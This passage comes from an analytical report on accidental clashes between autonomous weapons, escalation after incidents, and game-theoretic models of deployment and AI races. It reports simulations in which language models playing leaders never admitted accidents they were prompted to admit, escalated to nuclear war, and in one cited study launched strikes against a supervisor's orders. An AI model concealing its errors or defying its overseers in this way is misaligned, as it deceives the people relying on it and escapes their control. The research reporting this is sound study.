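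Physical limits slow the exchange. A drone that attacks by ramming, at 50 metres a second, needs 20 seconds to reach a target a kilometre away. If the other side's software responds only after the impact, by sending a drone back the same distance, a round trip takes 40 seconds and seven take four minutes and 40 seconds. A supervisor might well step in before then, though the steepest part of the flash crash lasted about as long and the people watching did not stop it. The tenth-of-a-second loop applies only to weapons that react as soon as their sensors detect a launch or other sign of attack. A slower loop gives people more time, but the exchange still grows if the product of the response factors is above one.

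Ammunition also limits how large an exchange can get. In the example with both factors at 1.2, A has fired about 40 missiles and B about 32 by the end of the seventh round trip. If A's drones carry 40 missiles in total, A runs out and the exchange stops there. A single clash can therefore destroy only what the weapons within reach can hit before their ammunition runs out. For the interaction loss to be much larger, clashes would have to be frequent, draw in neighbouring forces, or lead the governments to widen the fight.

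Markets and autonomous weapons also differ in what happens when a participant drops out. In the flash crash, traders who stopped buying deepened the fall, whereas a weapon that stops firing weakens the feedback loop. Software that stops acting when its data make no sense would therefore be a hazard in a market but might make a standoff safer. However, as Altmann and Sauer point out, if the attack is real, the side whose weapons hold fire may lose them.

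Some feedback loops may include people. Brown and his co-authors describe a commander who receives a machine's warning of an invasion, with several proposed responses and only minutes to choose. The commander may simply accept the machine's judgement. If the opposing commander does the same, the two systems are in effect reacting to each other, and human involvement might delay escalation without preventing it. But this could also happen under mutual human control, with a person approving every attack on both sides. Since c_P counts only losses beyond those expected under mutual human control, this part of the danger would not add to it.

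### Simulations and trials since 2025

A limited search found no simulation or field trial from 2025 or 2026 that tested whether opposing autonomous weapons would start a fight by accident. Militaries may have run such tests in secret. The published work addresses related questions.

Two simulations, partly by the same researchers, cover deliberate combat between swarms. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) simulates a red swarm heading for a valuable target and a blue swarm trying to intercept it. The chance of a kill between any red and blue pair depends on the distance between them. Fairly simple formulas described which side won, with sharp boundaries between success and failure. The researchers wrote the rules for both sides but could not have guessed the formulas from them. They have not checked the results against real drones.

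In *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control*, Walton, Kaminer and colleagues (2026) found that a small modelling choice could change the predicted outcome. In one version of their model, defenders that had almost certainly been destroyed continued to repel attackers, and the software that planned the defence exploited this. The error, which they call "ghost herding", made the defence look far stronger than it was. A military that relied on simulation to predict a clash with a rival would face the same kind of risk, and would also have to guess the rules governing the rival's systems.

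Walton and her co-authors also review earlier studies of swarms that collide without shooting. In one, by Kolon and Schwartz, the swarms could merge into a flock, circle together or scatter, depending on communication delays, the angle of the collision and how strongly the drones reacted to one another. Hindes and colleagues then calculated the critical strength of reaction between the swarms that separates scattering from circling together. This resembles the threshold in the feedback example, where a small change in either side's rule can switch the pair from one kind of behaviour to another. Robot experiments have reproduced some of the predicted changes of pattern within swarms, which is modest evidence that such thresholds also occur in real systems.

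Other researchers have let AI language models play national leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three commercial models fought 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another. Occasionally the program replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only that model that this was an accident. No model chose to give way or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment by Rivera and colleagues, in which all five models tested escalated in some way, even from a neutral start. These results suggest that AI systems do not de-escalate conflicts with each other by default. But the models acted as governments and, in Payne's games, reasoned at length before each move, so the results are weak evidence of how weapons that react in a fraction of a second would behave.

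Flight trials have moved quickly, but with only one country's aircraft. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced in July that an AI system was flying a modified F-16 fighter while a person supervised. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in November uncrewed American combat aircraft flew together and practised tactics against opponents beyond visual range. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes mock dogfights involving AI as routine. It is unclear how many of these had AI flying both aircraft. Even those that did would be tests of American software against American software when everyone involved expected a fight, whereas an accidental clash would involve a rival's software during a patrol on which neither side had planned to shoot.

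## Whether an accidental clash grows into a wider conflict

Ammunition limits what two swarms can destroy in a single clash, so most of the possible harm from an accident depends on what the two sides do next. An unplanned exchange of fire may change little in a war already under way, but it is more dangerous in a crisis, when opposing forces are close together and neither government has yet decided to fight.

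Attacks that no government ordered happened before autonomous weapons existed. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without Moscow's permission. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, writes that this nearly led to American strikes on air defence sites on the island. President Kennedy said that if more planes came under fire, the United States should destroy the missile sites from the air. His brother Robert reportedly made a veiled threat of such strikes during the negotiations that ended the crisis. The shootdown made war more likely for a time, but both governments avoided it.

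### The steps from an incident to a war

An accident becomes a war only after several steps. A government learns that something has attacked its forces, judges whether the rival meant the attack, and chooses how to respond. The rival interprets that response and may respond in turn. The conflict can stop growing at any of these steps, for instance if the victim accepts that the attack was a mistake. Autonomy can affect every step, and sometimes makes escalation less likely.

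A government may not know what its weapon has hit if the weapon has no radio link. The drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, so it could not report back. A government in that position may first hear of an accident from the victim, and will have no explanation ready. Software might help the victim decide how to respond, however. Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on new military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that faster recognition of a missile launch could give leaders more time to consider their response. His article is mainly about nuclear weapons.

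Judging intent is harder when software fired the shot. Horowitz points out that it is difficult to signal that a software failure was an accident, and that outsiders cannot see how much autonomy a weapon has. A state that had attacked on purpose might also blame a malfunction, so the claim alone is weak evidence. Grounding every weapon of the same type, much as the US Air Force did with Patriot in 2003, would be more convincing because the state would give up the use of those weapons. But in a crisis a commander might not dare to ground the weapons that react fastest.

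If the weapons may return fire on their own, software responds first to an accidental clash. Otherwise people do, and they may rely on a machine's account of what happened. In 1983, the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov received a false warning of nuclear attack and reported it as a malfunction. Horowitz warns that *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement, could make an officer in Petrov's position less likely to suspect an error. Time pressure adds to the problem because people who must decide quickly tend to go with their first impression.

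A commander may retaliate by firing a single missile at an empty launcher to show that the matter can end there. RAND, an American research organisation, concluded in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict. Software that detects only the missile would respond as it would to any other missile.

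### Losing a drone and losing a crew

If an accidental clash destroys only machines, leaders may see little reason to go to war over it. Lin-Greenberg describes two cases that fit this idea. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia made no visible response. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

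In the other pair, both aircraft were American. In 1969 North Korea shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft and killed 31 people, and a massive American mobilisation followed. On 20 June 2019, when relations were already tense, Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, an uncrewed surveillance aircraft worth about $130 million. The United States responded with a cyberattack but did not strike Iran. President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if anyone had been on board, and reportedly thought it disproportionate to risk major escalation over the loss of a machine. The World's *ladder theory part i* (2022) also credits the lack of a crew with keeping the shootdown from starting a broader war.

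Such cases differ in many ways besides the presence of a crew, so Lin-Greenberg ran a wargame in which nothing else varied. Twenty-eight people with military experience formed seven teams, each playing a planning cell at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, a fictional country had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was crewed and that all four people on board had died. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response.

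None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike, while all three that lost a crew did. The drone teams proposed responses such as a diplomatic protest, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. One drone team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator". *Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) quotes another player as saying that putting a person in the aircraft "changes the interaction between states".

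Only seven teams took part, but chance differences between them are unlikely to explain the split. If three of the seven would have recommended strikes whichever type of aircraft they lost, random assignment would have had a 1 in 35 chance of putting exactly those three in the crewed group.

Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose among five responses ranging from no action to a limited air strike on the missile site. On average they favoured stronger responses to losing a crewed aircraft than to losing a drone, even when the pilot had survived, so deaths explain only part of the difference.

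All of these tests concern a single shootdown that the rival carried out on purpose. An accident should provoke less anger if the victim believes it was an accident. But two swarms might lose hundreds of drones in minutes, which could leave a side unable to watch or defend a border. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken when losses mount and begin to damage a state's ability to operate. Even the teams that had lost one drone worried that doing nothing would invite further attacks, and one threatened military retaliation if another drone was shot down.

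Restraint can also make confrontations more common. Leaders who expect little retaliation for shooting down a drone may be more willing to do it, as Lin-Greenberg found in a further wargame, and they may send drones to places where they would not risk a crew. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk by Lin-Greenberg, describes more frequent but generally less intense conflicts. The overall danger could rise or fall. If drones tripled the number of confrontations and made each one half as likely to grow into a war, there would be 50 per cent more wars.

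### Whether a malfunction works as an excuse

A government whose weapon fired by mistake can say that the machine malfunctioned. In principle, this makes it easier to avoid escalation because that government need not defend the attack and its opponent need not retaliate, but the experimental evidence is less encouraging.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advise an American president during a fictional crisis near Taiwan. A US aircraft carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels. In the first move, the teams recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, every team learned that the president had used the weapon regardless of their advice, and that it had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. The researchers randomly varied whether China then sought to escalate or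 to keep the status quo.

Most players responded with at least some aggressive measures, even though their own side was at fault. Of the teams that had acted aggressively in the first move, 94 per cent did so again after the accident, while 65 per cent (plus or minus about 15 percentage points) of those that had first tried to calm the crisis turned to aggressive measures. The teams' choices also depended on China's posture, which suggests that the victim's first reaction can strongly affect what follows.

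The game made restraint difficult, because the president's instructions ranked protecting American personnel and the carrier group above avoiding escalation. Its main limitation for this question is that no team faced a version in which a human gunner had caused the casualties, so it cannot show whether a machine's mistake is easier to forgive than a person's.

Research on civilian accidents suggests that people readily blame machines. In three studies of hypothetical car crashes, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) found that participants often blamed machine drivers as much as human drivers in similar roles. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) cites other research in which people blame machines for the harm they cause. But this helps a government little if people also blame it for the actions of its machines. Unlike a passenger in a self-driving car, who may have had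 no say in how it drives, a government that deployed an autonomous weapon chose to let it act without a person's approval, and the victims may hold that choice against the government.

### When weapons act before leaders do

An excuse for an accidental clash helps only if the fighting stops long enough for someone to offer it. RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in its wargame. Players also switched their systems to different autonomous settings to show resolve. This combination is worrying because a side that raises the level of autonomy to look determined gives up some control just when a mistake could do the most harm. RAND calls the report exploratory, though, and a wargame can show that such escalation is plausible but not how often it would happen.

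Whether a clash spreads depends largely on what the weapons may attack. If each side's drones may fire only at drones that have fired on them, a clash would leave a lot of wreckage, but the two governments would have hours or days to decide how to respond. If the drones may also attack the ships, launchers or airbases that the enemy drones came from, people could die on both sides before either government knew of the clash, and Lin-Greenberg's findings about lost drones would no longer apply. Militaries have a reason to allow such attacks, since destroying a launcher stops further drones from taking off. The rules about targets may therefore matter more than whether the software reacts in a tenth of a second or in ten seconds.

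### AI systems as advisers in a crisis

Leaders who have time to decide may ask an AI system for advice. Several research teams have tested how language models act in simulated crises. The models advise on policy or decide it but do not fire weapons, so the results bear on how a government might choose or interpret a response.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) is now mainly of historical interest, because the five models it tested are long out of date. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation, sometimes abruptly. None of the several changes the researchers made to the instructions had a statistically significant effect on a model's average level of escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto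 and Benz, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues with similar results for 12 newer models. In those simulations, models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk.

Payne's simulations are the most relevant here because they included accidents. On 46 turns, spread over 18 of the 21 games, the program made a model's move more aggressive than the model had chosen. Each time, it prompted the affected model to consider admitting the accident to its opponent, but no model ever admitted one. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression or as evidence that the model was unreliable.

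Accidents also produced two of the three cases in which a model reached all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a nuclear campaign that it described as limited to military targets in the other, and the program raised both choices to the top of the scale. Both crises were already extreme nuclear confrontations before the accidents.

Payne's rules may have made accidents harder to forgive. Each model announced an intention every turn before acting. The game let most memories fade but kept any occasion when an opponent went far beyond its announcement, so a serious accident would have stayed on record as a broken promise. The rules do less to explain why the models stayed silent about accidents, since they had an opportunity to admit them. They may have kept quiet because an admission reveals a loss of control, which could embolden the opponent. Human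 leaders might keep quiet for the same reason.

Other experiments suggest that a game's design can determine much of the result. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. The players avoided war when they set their own goals, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons once League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also let players write their own moves, while Payne's had them choose from a menu, so the cause of the difference in results is unclear.

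A model may also behave differently in a real crisis than in a game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models. Several refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision appeared as a move in an academic game. A model that refused to advise a government would not push it towards war, though it would not help calm the crisis either.

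### Horowitz's assessment

The arguments about speed and restraint mostly concern different stages of a conflict. Speed affects how much the weapons destroy before anyone can intervene, while the absence of a crew and the option of blaming a malfunction affect what leaders do afterwards. Both arguments can be true of the same clash, and the outcome then depends on how much damage has been done by the time leaders hear of it.

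Horowitz reviews a similar dispute about AI and nuclear war and concludes that there is not yet enough evidence to settle it. One danger is that leaders who expect a very fast conventional war may prepare to launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, or authorize lower-ranking commanders to use them. An accidental clash between drones would then be far more dangerous, even if no autonomous weapon carried a nuclear warhead.

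Horowitz counters that many predictions of disaster assume militaries will act against their own interests. Armed forces want weapons that work, and leaders generally want to control whether a conflict grows, so they have strong reasons to test software and limit what it may decide. This reasoning is more persuasive for nuclear weapons than for drones. A general who would never let software launch a nuclear missile may still let it shoot at a drone, because waiting for a person could mean losing the fight.

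Horowitz thinks the pessimists and the optimists may be right at different times. People often trust a new technology too much at first. After failures they may trust it too little, even as it improves. With experience, their trust comes to match what the technology can do. If autonomous weapons follow this pattern, an accident is most likely to escalate soon after deployment, when commanders may accept a machine's report of an attack without checking it. Horowitz calls this model notional, and two rivals may go through these stages at different times, so an experienced military could still face one that trusts its new weapons too much.

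The expected harm from the same drone accident could also be much higher in one rivalry than in another, depending on how secure each side believes its nuclear forces to be. Horowitz expects a state to take fewer risks with AI in its nuclear forces if it is confident of its *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. North Korea, or perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted to automate than the United States.

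### Accidents against a rival that has kept human control

Escalation can also begin when only one side has deployed. Its weapon may attack a patrol boat or a border post by mistake, and the rival may retaliate. The deployer's losses in the fighting that follows count toward *c_T*, the accident cost of deploying alone, and the rival's losses count toward *c_S*. The deployer's losses can therefore offset the temptation to deploy alone.

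Lin-Greenberg's results suggest that such an accident could be more dangerous than a clash between two uncrewed fleets, because it is more likely to kill someone. Suppose, for illustration, that a side deploying alone would attack its rival by mistake ten times in a decade and kill people in four of those attacks. If both sides deployed and mostly drones faced each other, there might be 30 clashes, three of them deadly. Governments that retaliate mainly for deaths would have four occasions to retaliate in the first case and three in the second, even though the second has three times as many incidents.

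The comparison could also go the other way. A rival that keeps human control can still use remotely piloted drones, since the policy requires a person to approve attacks, not to be on board. Its officers may check what happened before firing back, whereas opposing software might return fire at once and hit a crewed base. How much of the escalation cost falls on a side that deploys alone therefore depends on how many people the rival has within reach of the weapons and how patient its officers are.

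## How large the accident cost must be

Accidents cost a side c_T when only it deploys, c_S when only its rival does, and c_P when both do. Subtracting these costs from T, S and P gives this side's payoffs in the table. The rival's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival keeps human control | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **This side keeps human control** | R | S − c_S |
| **This side deploys** | T − c_T | P − c_P |

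If the rival keeps human control, this side gets R by doing the same and T − c_T by deploying. Keeping human control is therefore better, and mutual human control is stable, when c_T exceeds the temptation g = T − R. Neither c_S nor c_P appears in this condition, so the damage that two fleets of autonomous weapons might do to each other does not affect it, however great.

If the rival has deployed, a side gets P − c_P by deploying too and S − c_S by holding back. Deploying remains better, and mutual deployment remains stable, as long as c_P − c_S is less than P − S, the matching gain m. The difference c_P − c_S is the extra accident loss a side incurs by deploying when its rival already has. Losses it would suffer from the rival's weapons either way appear in both c_P and c_S, so they cancel.

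Suppose again that accidents cost a side 0.5 if it alone deploys, 0.1 if only its rival does and 2 if both do. With the base payoffs (R = 0, T = 3, P = −1, S = −4), g and m are both 3. Deploying alone adds 0.5 in accident costs, which is less than g, and joining a rival that has deployed adds 1.9, which is less than m. Deploying therefore still brings a higher payoff than restraint, at 2.5 instead of 0 against a restrained rival and −3 instead of −4.1 against one that has deployed. Both sides still deploy, and accidents lower each side's payoff from −1 to −3.

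### The four games

Combining the two conditions gives four possible games.

| | c_P − c_S below m | c_P − c_S above m |
|---|---|---|
| **c_T below g** | Prisoner's dilemma: both deploy | Chicken: one deploys and the other holds back |
| **c_T above g** | Stag hunt: both keep human control, or both deploy | Human control is each side's best choice whatever the rival does |

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes defecting out of greed, to exploit a partner who cooperates, from defecting out of fear, to avoid being exploited. Chicken involves only greed, the stag hunt only fear, and the prisoner's dilemma both. Here, c_T reduces greed and c_P − c_S reduces fear.

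The bottom right cell has no settled name. *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* sorts games by the same two quantities and calls this one the "Trivial game" because it contains no dilemma. It would be important to military planners, since neither side would need to trust the other or sign anything.

People often model autonomous weapons as a particular game without stating any costs. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, includes a defence minister who must choose between verifiable limits on lethal autonomous weapons and rapid deployment. It classifies this scenario as a prisoner's dilemma and prints answers from two models, rapid deployment from Grok 4.1 Fast and limits from Claude Opus 4.5. Yet the minister's public fears technology "we cannot control". If losing control would cost the minister's state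 more than g when it deployed alone, the scenario would not be a prisoner's dilemma.

### When both sides would rather deploy

The table assumes that both sides prefer mutual human control to mutual deployment, but they may not. If drones on both sides took over the most dangerous work, for example, each army might lose fewer soldiers, and P could exceed R. *A single ‘weight-lifting’ game covers all kinds of games* treats this as another type of game, in which everyone defects and there is no dilemma.

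Suppose P is 1 instead of −1 and the other payoffs stay the same. Unless c_P exceeds P − R, which is 1, the two governments have nothing to negotiate about, because both are happier with the weapons than without them. If c_P is 2, mutual deployment yields −1, and the accidents have created a prisoner's dilemma.

When P is 1, the matching gain m is 5. If clashes are the only accidents, both sides therefore welcome deployment when c_P is below 1, face a prisoner's dilemma when it is between 1 and 5, and play chicken when it is above 5, so no value of c_P produces a stag hunt.

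A high c_T could make mutual human control stable even if P − c_P remained above R. For example, allies might punish a state that deployed autonomous weapons alone but tolerate two that did so together. Each side would then keep human control only because the other did, and both would gain by giving it up at the same time.

### The same damage, borne by different people

With the base payoffs, suppose that autonomous weapons never have accidents on their own but that clashes between opposing fleets are very costly, so c_P is 5 and the other costs are zero.

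| | Rival keeps human control | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **This side keeps human control** | 0, 0 | −4, 3 |
| **This side deploys** | 3, −4 | −6, −6 |

The result is a game of chicken, because −4 is better than −6. Raising c_P to a million would not change the payoff of 3 that a side gets by deploying alone.

A large clash cost can still make deployment rarer. In the equilibrium where each side chooses at random, each deploys with a probability of 60 per cent. This makes the other side indifferent, because holding back (−4 × 0.6) and deploying (3 × 0.4 − 6 × 0.6) both bring −2.4 on average. If c_P were 50, the probability would be only 6 per cent, and both sides would hold back 88 per cent of the time. Governments do not make such decisions at random, but the percentages can also describe how likely each thinks the other is to deploy. Even at 6 per cent, a side holds back only because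 it thinks the other might deploy. If it became certain that its rival would hold back, it would deploy, so each side would have reason to convince the other that it would deploy no matter what.

Suppose instead that any deployment, by either side or both, costs each side 4. This might be the expected cost of a war that a stray attack could start.

| | Rival keeps human control | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
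| **This side keeps human control** | 0, 0 | −8, −1 |
| **This side deploys** | −1, −8 | −5, −5 |

This is a stag hunt. Deploying alone brings −1, so a side that trusts its rival to keep human control prefers to keep it too. A side that expects its rival to deploy still prefers to deploy, which brings −5 instead of −8. Any shared cost above 3 has the same effect, but mutual deployment remains stable however large the shared cost is. If it were 1,000, a side facing a deployed rival would get −1,001 by deploying and −1,004 by keeping human control.

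Holding the damage from mutual deployment constant makes the comparison starker. In every row of the next table, each side loses 4 to accidents when both deploy. The rows differ only in what happens when one side deploys alone.

| Who bears the accidents | c_T | c_S | c_P | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides, but only once both have deployed | 0 | 0 | 4 | Chicken |
| Both sides, as soon as either deploys | 4 | 4 | 4 | Stag hunt |
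| Each deployer, from its own weapons | 4 | 0 | 4 | Human control is best whatever the rival does |
| The other side, from the deployer's weapons | 0 | 4 | 4 | Prisoner's dilemma |

An analyst could not tell which of the four games the governments were playing from the damage two opposing fleets would do alone. The last row is the worst, since both sides deploy and end at −5.

### Costs that add up

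The stag hunt requires an unusual kind of accident: c_P in that row is no larger than c_T, so a second fleet of autonomous weapons adds nothing to the damage.

Let i be the interaction loss, the damage that two fleets do beyond the sum of their separate accidents, so that c_P = c_T + c_S + i. A side that joins a deployed rival therefore takes on c_P − c_S = c_T + i, the accidents of its own weapons plus the interaction loss. The stag hunt requires c_T > g and c_T + i < m, so c_T must lie between g and m − i.

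With g and m both at 3, no value of c_T meets this requirement unless i is negative. In the shared-cost example it was, since 4 − (4 + 4) = −4. If the two fleets' accidents had simply added up, c_P would have been 8. Deploying against a deployed rival would then have brought −9 instead of −8, and human control would have been the better choice throughout. The next table keeps g at 3 and shows what happens as c_T rises, for two values each of the matching gain and the interaction loss. (A matching gain of 5 corresponds to S = −6, a side that fears falling behind more than in the base payoffs.)

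| Matching gain m | Interaction loss i | Prisoner's dilemma | In between | Human control best whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | c_T below 3 | Nothing | c_T above 3 |
| 3 | 1.4 | c_T below 1.6 | Chicken, 1.6 to 3 | c_T above 3 |
| 5 | 0 | c_T below 3 | Stag hunt, 3 to 5 | c_T above 5 |
| 5 | 1.4 | c_T below 3 | Stag hunt, 3 to 3.6 | c_T above 3.6 |

When costs add up, a stag hunt appears only if the matching gain exceeds the temptation by more than the interaction loss. Clashes between machines narrow the range in which it appears. But a high enough c_T produces the fourth game in every row, and that game is better for restraint than the stag hunt.

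Adding a second fleet nearly doubles a small risk of war. If each fleet has an independent 10 per cent chance of starting a war, the combined chance is 19 per cent. It is less than 20 per cent because errors by both fleets can start the same war, whose losses count only once. The risk would stay level only if something offset the risk added by the second fleet, such as the milder retaliation that Lin-Greenberg's results suggest when only drones are lost.

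### The RAND model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a threshold of this kind for a different race. It models two countries trying to build AI able to replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. Each chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk.

Exactly one country gets there first and receives A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below 50 per cent. If either country accelerates, both incur a cost c, which stands for catastrophes such as an AI that escapes control or a war between great powers.

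Let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 25 per cent. Two countries at the baseline pace can each expect 6, the average of 10 and 2. A country that accelerates alone can expect 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, minus c. The one it leaves behind can expect 4 − c, and two that both accelerate can expect 6 − c each. Accelerating alone is worth 2 before the cost, so mutual restraint is stable if c is above 2. In general the condition is

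c > (0.5 − x)(A − B),

where 0.5 − x is the improvement in a country's chance of winning and A − B is what winning adds. Below the threshold Abraham and colleagues have a prisoner's dilemma. Above it they have what they call a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable and both countries prefer restraint. It is a stag hunt by another name.

In the notation used for weapons, their model sets c_T = c_S = c_P = c, which is the shared case. The temptation and the matching gain are always equal in the model, because accelerating shifts the odds by the same amount whatever the other country does. R also equals P before the cost, because the two countries divide the same prizes whether they race or not. Any cost above zero therefore creates a dilemma, and a cost above the threshold turns it into a stag hunt.

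Abraham and colleagues list the fixed cost among the model's limitations, and note that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one. If the other numbers stay the same but the cost is 1 when one country accelerates and 4 when both do, accelerating alone brings 7 instead of 6. Against a country that has accelerated, the baseline pace brings 3 and accelerating brings 2. This is a game of chicken, which they set aside in their appendix as unrealistic because, in their model, it would require such things as a catastrophe with a negative cost. That conclusion depends on holding c fixed. If a second country adds to the danger by accelerating, chicken can arise without such assumptions.

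If the cost is 3 when one country accelerates and 6 when both do, each country does best at the baseline pace, whatever the other does. Assuming a fixed cost therefore leaves out both a bad possibility and a good one.

The assumption of a shared cost is easier to defend for the technology Abraham and colleagues have in mind, because an AI that escaped everyone's control might well harm both its maker and its maker's rival. When Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, Iraq suffered no comparable harm. The RAND condition, when applied to autonomous weapons, should therefore use c_T in place of c, not the total expected damage from accidents.

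### Why a shared catastrophe may deter nobody

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) studies almost the same situation and reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the decision to deploy. Tan's main subject is also advanced AI, but he names autonomous weapons as another plausible case.

In Tan's model, the side that deploys first, the leader, pays an investment cost I. With probability π the technology works safely and the leader gets its value V. Otherwise both sides suffer a loss D. In a winner-take-all race, the leader can expect πV − (1 − π)D − I and the follower can expect −(1 − π)D. The expected loss (1 − π)D is the same for both, so it cancels when a side compares leading with following.

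If V = 20, π = 0.8, D = 100 and I = 10, leading is worth 16 − 20 − 10 = −14 and following is worth −20, so each side would rather lead, even at a loss. If D rises to 1,000, leading is worth −194 and following −200, so leading is still better by 6. Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". The region grows with D because the V at which a side with no rival would take the risk rises from 37.5 when D is 100 to 262.5 when D is 1,000.

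The two results are compatible. Tan points out that the RAND model describes a choice made before a race begins, while his own model takes the rival's acceleration as the default. In the payoff tables above, Abraham and colleagues compare the two entries in the left-hand column, where the rival is restrained, and find that a shared cost matters. Tan in effect compares the entries in the right-hand column, where the rival accelerates and the shared cost cancels out. A shared accident cost can therefore keep two restrained rivals from starting a race, but it gives neither a reason to stop once it expects the other to accelerate.

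A cost that falls only on the deployer does not cancel out when leading is compared with following. In the example, a penalty of 50 on the leader if the technology failed would lower the value of leading by 0.2 × 50 = 10, from −14 to −24. Following, still at −20, would then be better. The penalty Tan has in mind is a deposit that a developer must make in advance and forfeit for unsafe deployment. With weapons, the deployer bears some of the penalty even without a regulator, because it loses aircraft and soldiers to its own errors.

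Tan also shows how a danger can speed up deployment. A side that believes its own technology is safer than its rival's gains D times the difference in safety by deploying first. At D = 100, believing that one's own system is 80 per cent safe and the rival's 70 per cent adds 10 to the value of leading. This depends on the first deployment preventing the second. Deploying safe drones does not stop a rival from launching unsafe ones, so the argument applies to weapons only to the extent that a side's own fleet can shoot down the rival's faulty machines.

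### Two other routes to a stag hunt

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task, is a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each state should prefer restraint if the other is restrained. They accept that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, as advocates of racing believe, but give three reasons for restraint. A system able to overwhelm any army would also threaten the state that built it if it escaped control. A rival might attack to stop the project before it was finished. And whoever ran the system would hold enormous power at home.

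Their illustrative payoffs give each state 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, one state gets 2 and the other gets 0. The printed table gives the 2 to the cooperator, which would make cooperation the best choice whatever the other state did and leave no dilemma of trust. Their text requires the reverse, so the two figures are evidently transposed. With the 2 going to the defector, the payoffs rank R > T > P > S (10 > 2 > 1 > 0), and the game is a stag hunt.

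These numbers express a ranking that Katzke and Futerman have argued for in words. They include no accident cost, so they don't give a threshold. The verbal argument does usefully link benefit to danger, however. Losing control of a stronger system would be worse, so T and c_T rise together. This link doesn't hold for autonomous weapons, because a drone that recognises targets more accurately is both more useful to its owner and less likely to hit the wrong thing.

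One of their examples does contain a threshold, though it is for the chance that the rival builds. The United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad. A government that cares only about survival would therefore build. It would hold back only if it put the chance of China building one below 10 per cent.

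*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, derives its stag hunt from explicit payoffs. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. The winner of a race gets W and the loser gets −W, unless the winner loses control of its system, which happens with probability q and costs both sides D. If both race, each is equally likely to win. Building alone is then worth (1 − q)W − qD on average, which is less than 0 when

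q > W/(W + D).

A 10 per cent risk of disaster is enough to make restraint stable if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1 per cent risk is enough if it is 99 times as bad. The post makes this point in response to a writer who claimed that deterrence requires a risk of well over 50 per cent. That would be true only if disaster were no worse than winning is good.

In this model, the accident cost differs somewhat between the winner and the loser. A disaster takes away the winner's prize, so c_T = q(W + D), but it also spares the loser from defeat, so c_S = q(D − W). If both sides race, c_P = qD. Joining a race therefore adds qW to a side's accident cost but gains it W, so mutual racing remains stable as long as disaster is less than certain (q < 1).

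The result depends on the assumption that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If the loser's system can cause one too, restraint can become the best choice whatever the rival does, as discussed in a comment under the post. If each side's system fails independently with the same probability q, two racers face a disaster with probability 1 − (1 − q)², and holding back against a racing rival is better when q > W/D. With D nine times W, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when q is below 10 per cent, a stag hunt when q is between 10 and about 11 per cent, and above that a game in which neither side should build.

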